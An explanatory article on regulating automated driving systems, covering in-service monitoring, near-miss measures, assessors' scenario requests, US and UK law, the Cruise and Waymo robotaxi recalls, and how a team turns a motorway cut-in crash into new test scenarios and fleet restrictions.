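The new rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles' performance on the road and report on it. The vehicles must also carry a system that stores safety-relevant data. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which occurrences count as critical. EU manufacturers must already collect data on incidents caused by the ADS, report the relevant ones to the authorities and the Commission, and have a process for updating vehicles when they find a safety gap.

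A manufacturer that waits for crashes will learn slowly, so it also needs to look for warning signs such as near misses. In October, the Commission presented research on ways to measure such signs, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The study used recordings of ordinary drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored each measure by how well it separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

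Those are good scores, but they still allow many false alarms. A measure that scores 0.88 might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal drives. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it catches. Such a measure can help select recordings for people to review, but its alarms should not be counted as failures in the safety case.

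### Can an assessor ask for a missing scenario?

An assessor who reads the cut-in record might notice that no lorry ever hides the other car. In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed a procedure for this situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could tell the manufacturer which scenarios were missing and request further evidence under an agreed protocol. The assessor could also ask for variations of existing tests, with different starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment. The variations could extend to or beyond the edge of the ODD, but they had to be reasonable and within what the manufacturer's test tools could do.

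The last condition has a weakness. A manufacturer whose simulator cannot represent a hidden car could argue that the request exceeds what its tools can do, even though a track test might still be possible. The assessor should then treat the missing capability as a gap in the evidence.

SAE's proposal does not appear to have become part of the regulation. The drafting group's May status report, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three accepted proposals for minor amendments, and SAE's is not among them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a companion proposal would have added similar wording to the explanation of the rules on confirmatory tests, which the assessor uses to check the manufacturer's results. That explanation is in a separate guidance document, which the UN forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical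 Regulation* (2026). The guidance cannot create new obligations, so SAE's wording would not be binding even if it appeared there.

Assessors would still have some freedom without it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission proposed explaining that assessors may choose confirmatory scenarios based on the ADS, its safety concept and the manufacturer's claims, and may run them in simulation. An assessor could therefore test how the ADS handles a hidden car if the simulator allowed it. SAE's procedure would also make the manufacturer fill the gap in its own evidence.

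### The United States and Britain

The United States voted for the GTR, but the vote did not change American law. After such a vote, each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the GTR, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In May, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for ADSs was in force. NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and will take comments until 31 July 2027. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls.

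Britain also voted for the GTR. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be authorised before it may drive itself and makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025, the government aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### Two failures on American roads

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In November, Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA covering 950 vehicles. It attributed the dragging to its collision-detection software, which could make a vehicle pull over when it should have stayed still. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

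California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. Monitoring is of little use to a regulator if the company leaves out the most important part of an incident.

Waymo's failures involved school buses, which American drivers must generally stop for when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar violations, some of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the district reported more violations after that. The National Transportation Safety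 Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

The recalls show that software on public roads contained both faults, so earlier testing had not led the companies to remove them. The recalls alone do not show why. The companies might never have simulated the situation, the simulator might have shown a safe result, or someone might have dismissed a failure.

Both cases suggest tests that a search for collisions would miss. If a simulation ends at the first impact, testers can't see what the vehicle does next. A rule that counts only collisions as failures will pass a robotaxi that drives around a school bus without touching anyone.

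### Turning an incident into a new scenario

Suppose the developers explain the 12 open crashes and release the vehicle, and a month later one of the released vehicles hits a car on a motorway. The ego vehicle was overtaking a lorry, and the car was in front of the lorry, both travelling at 20 m/s. The car crossed into the ego vehicle's lane 16 metres ahead of it, with the gap closing at 10 m/s. The lorry hid the car from the ego vehicle until 0.4 seconds after the car had crossed the line.

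The data that EU law requires the ADS to store would not be enough to reconstruct this. For each occurrence, the ADS records entries such as its type, the reason, the vehicle's position and the software version, with a time accurate to one second. In one second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. The manufacturer therefore needs its own sensor logs, and has to save them before the vehicle overwrites them. The team can then work through the incident like this:

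1. **Replay it with the existing parameters.** The toy vehicle needs a gap of 13.3 metres and has 16, so the simulated car stops in time.
2. **Find the missing factor.** The log shows that the ego vehicle saw the other car 0.4 seconds late. It therefore needed 17.3 metres and hit the car at 4 m/s.
3. **Make it a parameter.** The team adds the time for which the other car stays hidden after crossing the line, from 0 to 1 second. A coach, a van or a bend could also hide a car, so the new logical scenario includes those too.
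4. **Test the new scenario on the old software.** If the search cannot find the known crash, the team has described the problem badly.
5. **Fix the software and test it on new cases.** The original incident becomes a regression test, which the team repeats for every later version. The evidence for release comes from new held-out scenarios.

A patch for only the original incident can look convincing but fail when the details change slightly. Suppose the developers make the ADS react in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5 whenever a lorry is in the next lane. The ADS now needs 15.3 metres and avoids the crash with 0.7 metres to spare. But it still crashes if the lorry hides the car for 0.6 seconds, if the closing speed is 12 m/s, or if the vehicle hiding the car is a coach that the patch does not recognise.

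A better fix would limit the ADS's passing speed to 7 m/s whenever a large vehicle hides the road ahead. If the hidden car is travelling at the same speed as the vehicle behind it, the ADS needs 14.6 metres even when the car stays hidden for a second. The drawback is that the ego vehicle spends longer beside the lorry, so the team also has to test what happens if the lorry changes lanes.

Finding the missing factor may be harder if the ADS is an end-to-end neural network. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group consider whether such systems need their own rules. Its concerns included limited visibility into the systems' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after accidents.

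### Restricting the vehicle until the fix is ready

The fix may take weeks, and the fleet is still driving in the meantime. If 1,000 cars each meet ten cut-ins a day and 1% of those involve a hidden car, the fleet meets about 3,000 hidden-car cut-ins in its first month. One crash among them puts the 95% upper limit on the crash rate at about 0.16% per cut-in, which would allow nearly five crashes a month. That is far better than the worst case assumed before release, in which the ADS failed every time, but it hardly justifies waiting for the fix before acting.

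The release owner should decide whether to restrict the ODD, on advice from people who are not responsible for the fix. The company could stop using the ADS on motorways with heavy lorry traffic, or lower its speed near lorries. Any safety engineer should be able to impose a temporary restriction, because losing some journeys unnecessarily is better than risking a death. Only the release owner should be able to lift the restriction, with a new sign-off record.

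Public authorities also have some control, but how much depends on the place. In the EU, the authority must withdraw the certificate for a manufacturer's safety management system if it finds major violations that the manufacturer does not immediately address, and the vehicle's approval may also be withdrawn. California could take Cruise's driverless vehicles off its roads by suspending the company's permits. The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo did not stop.
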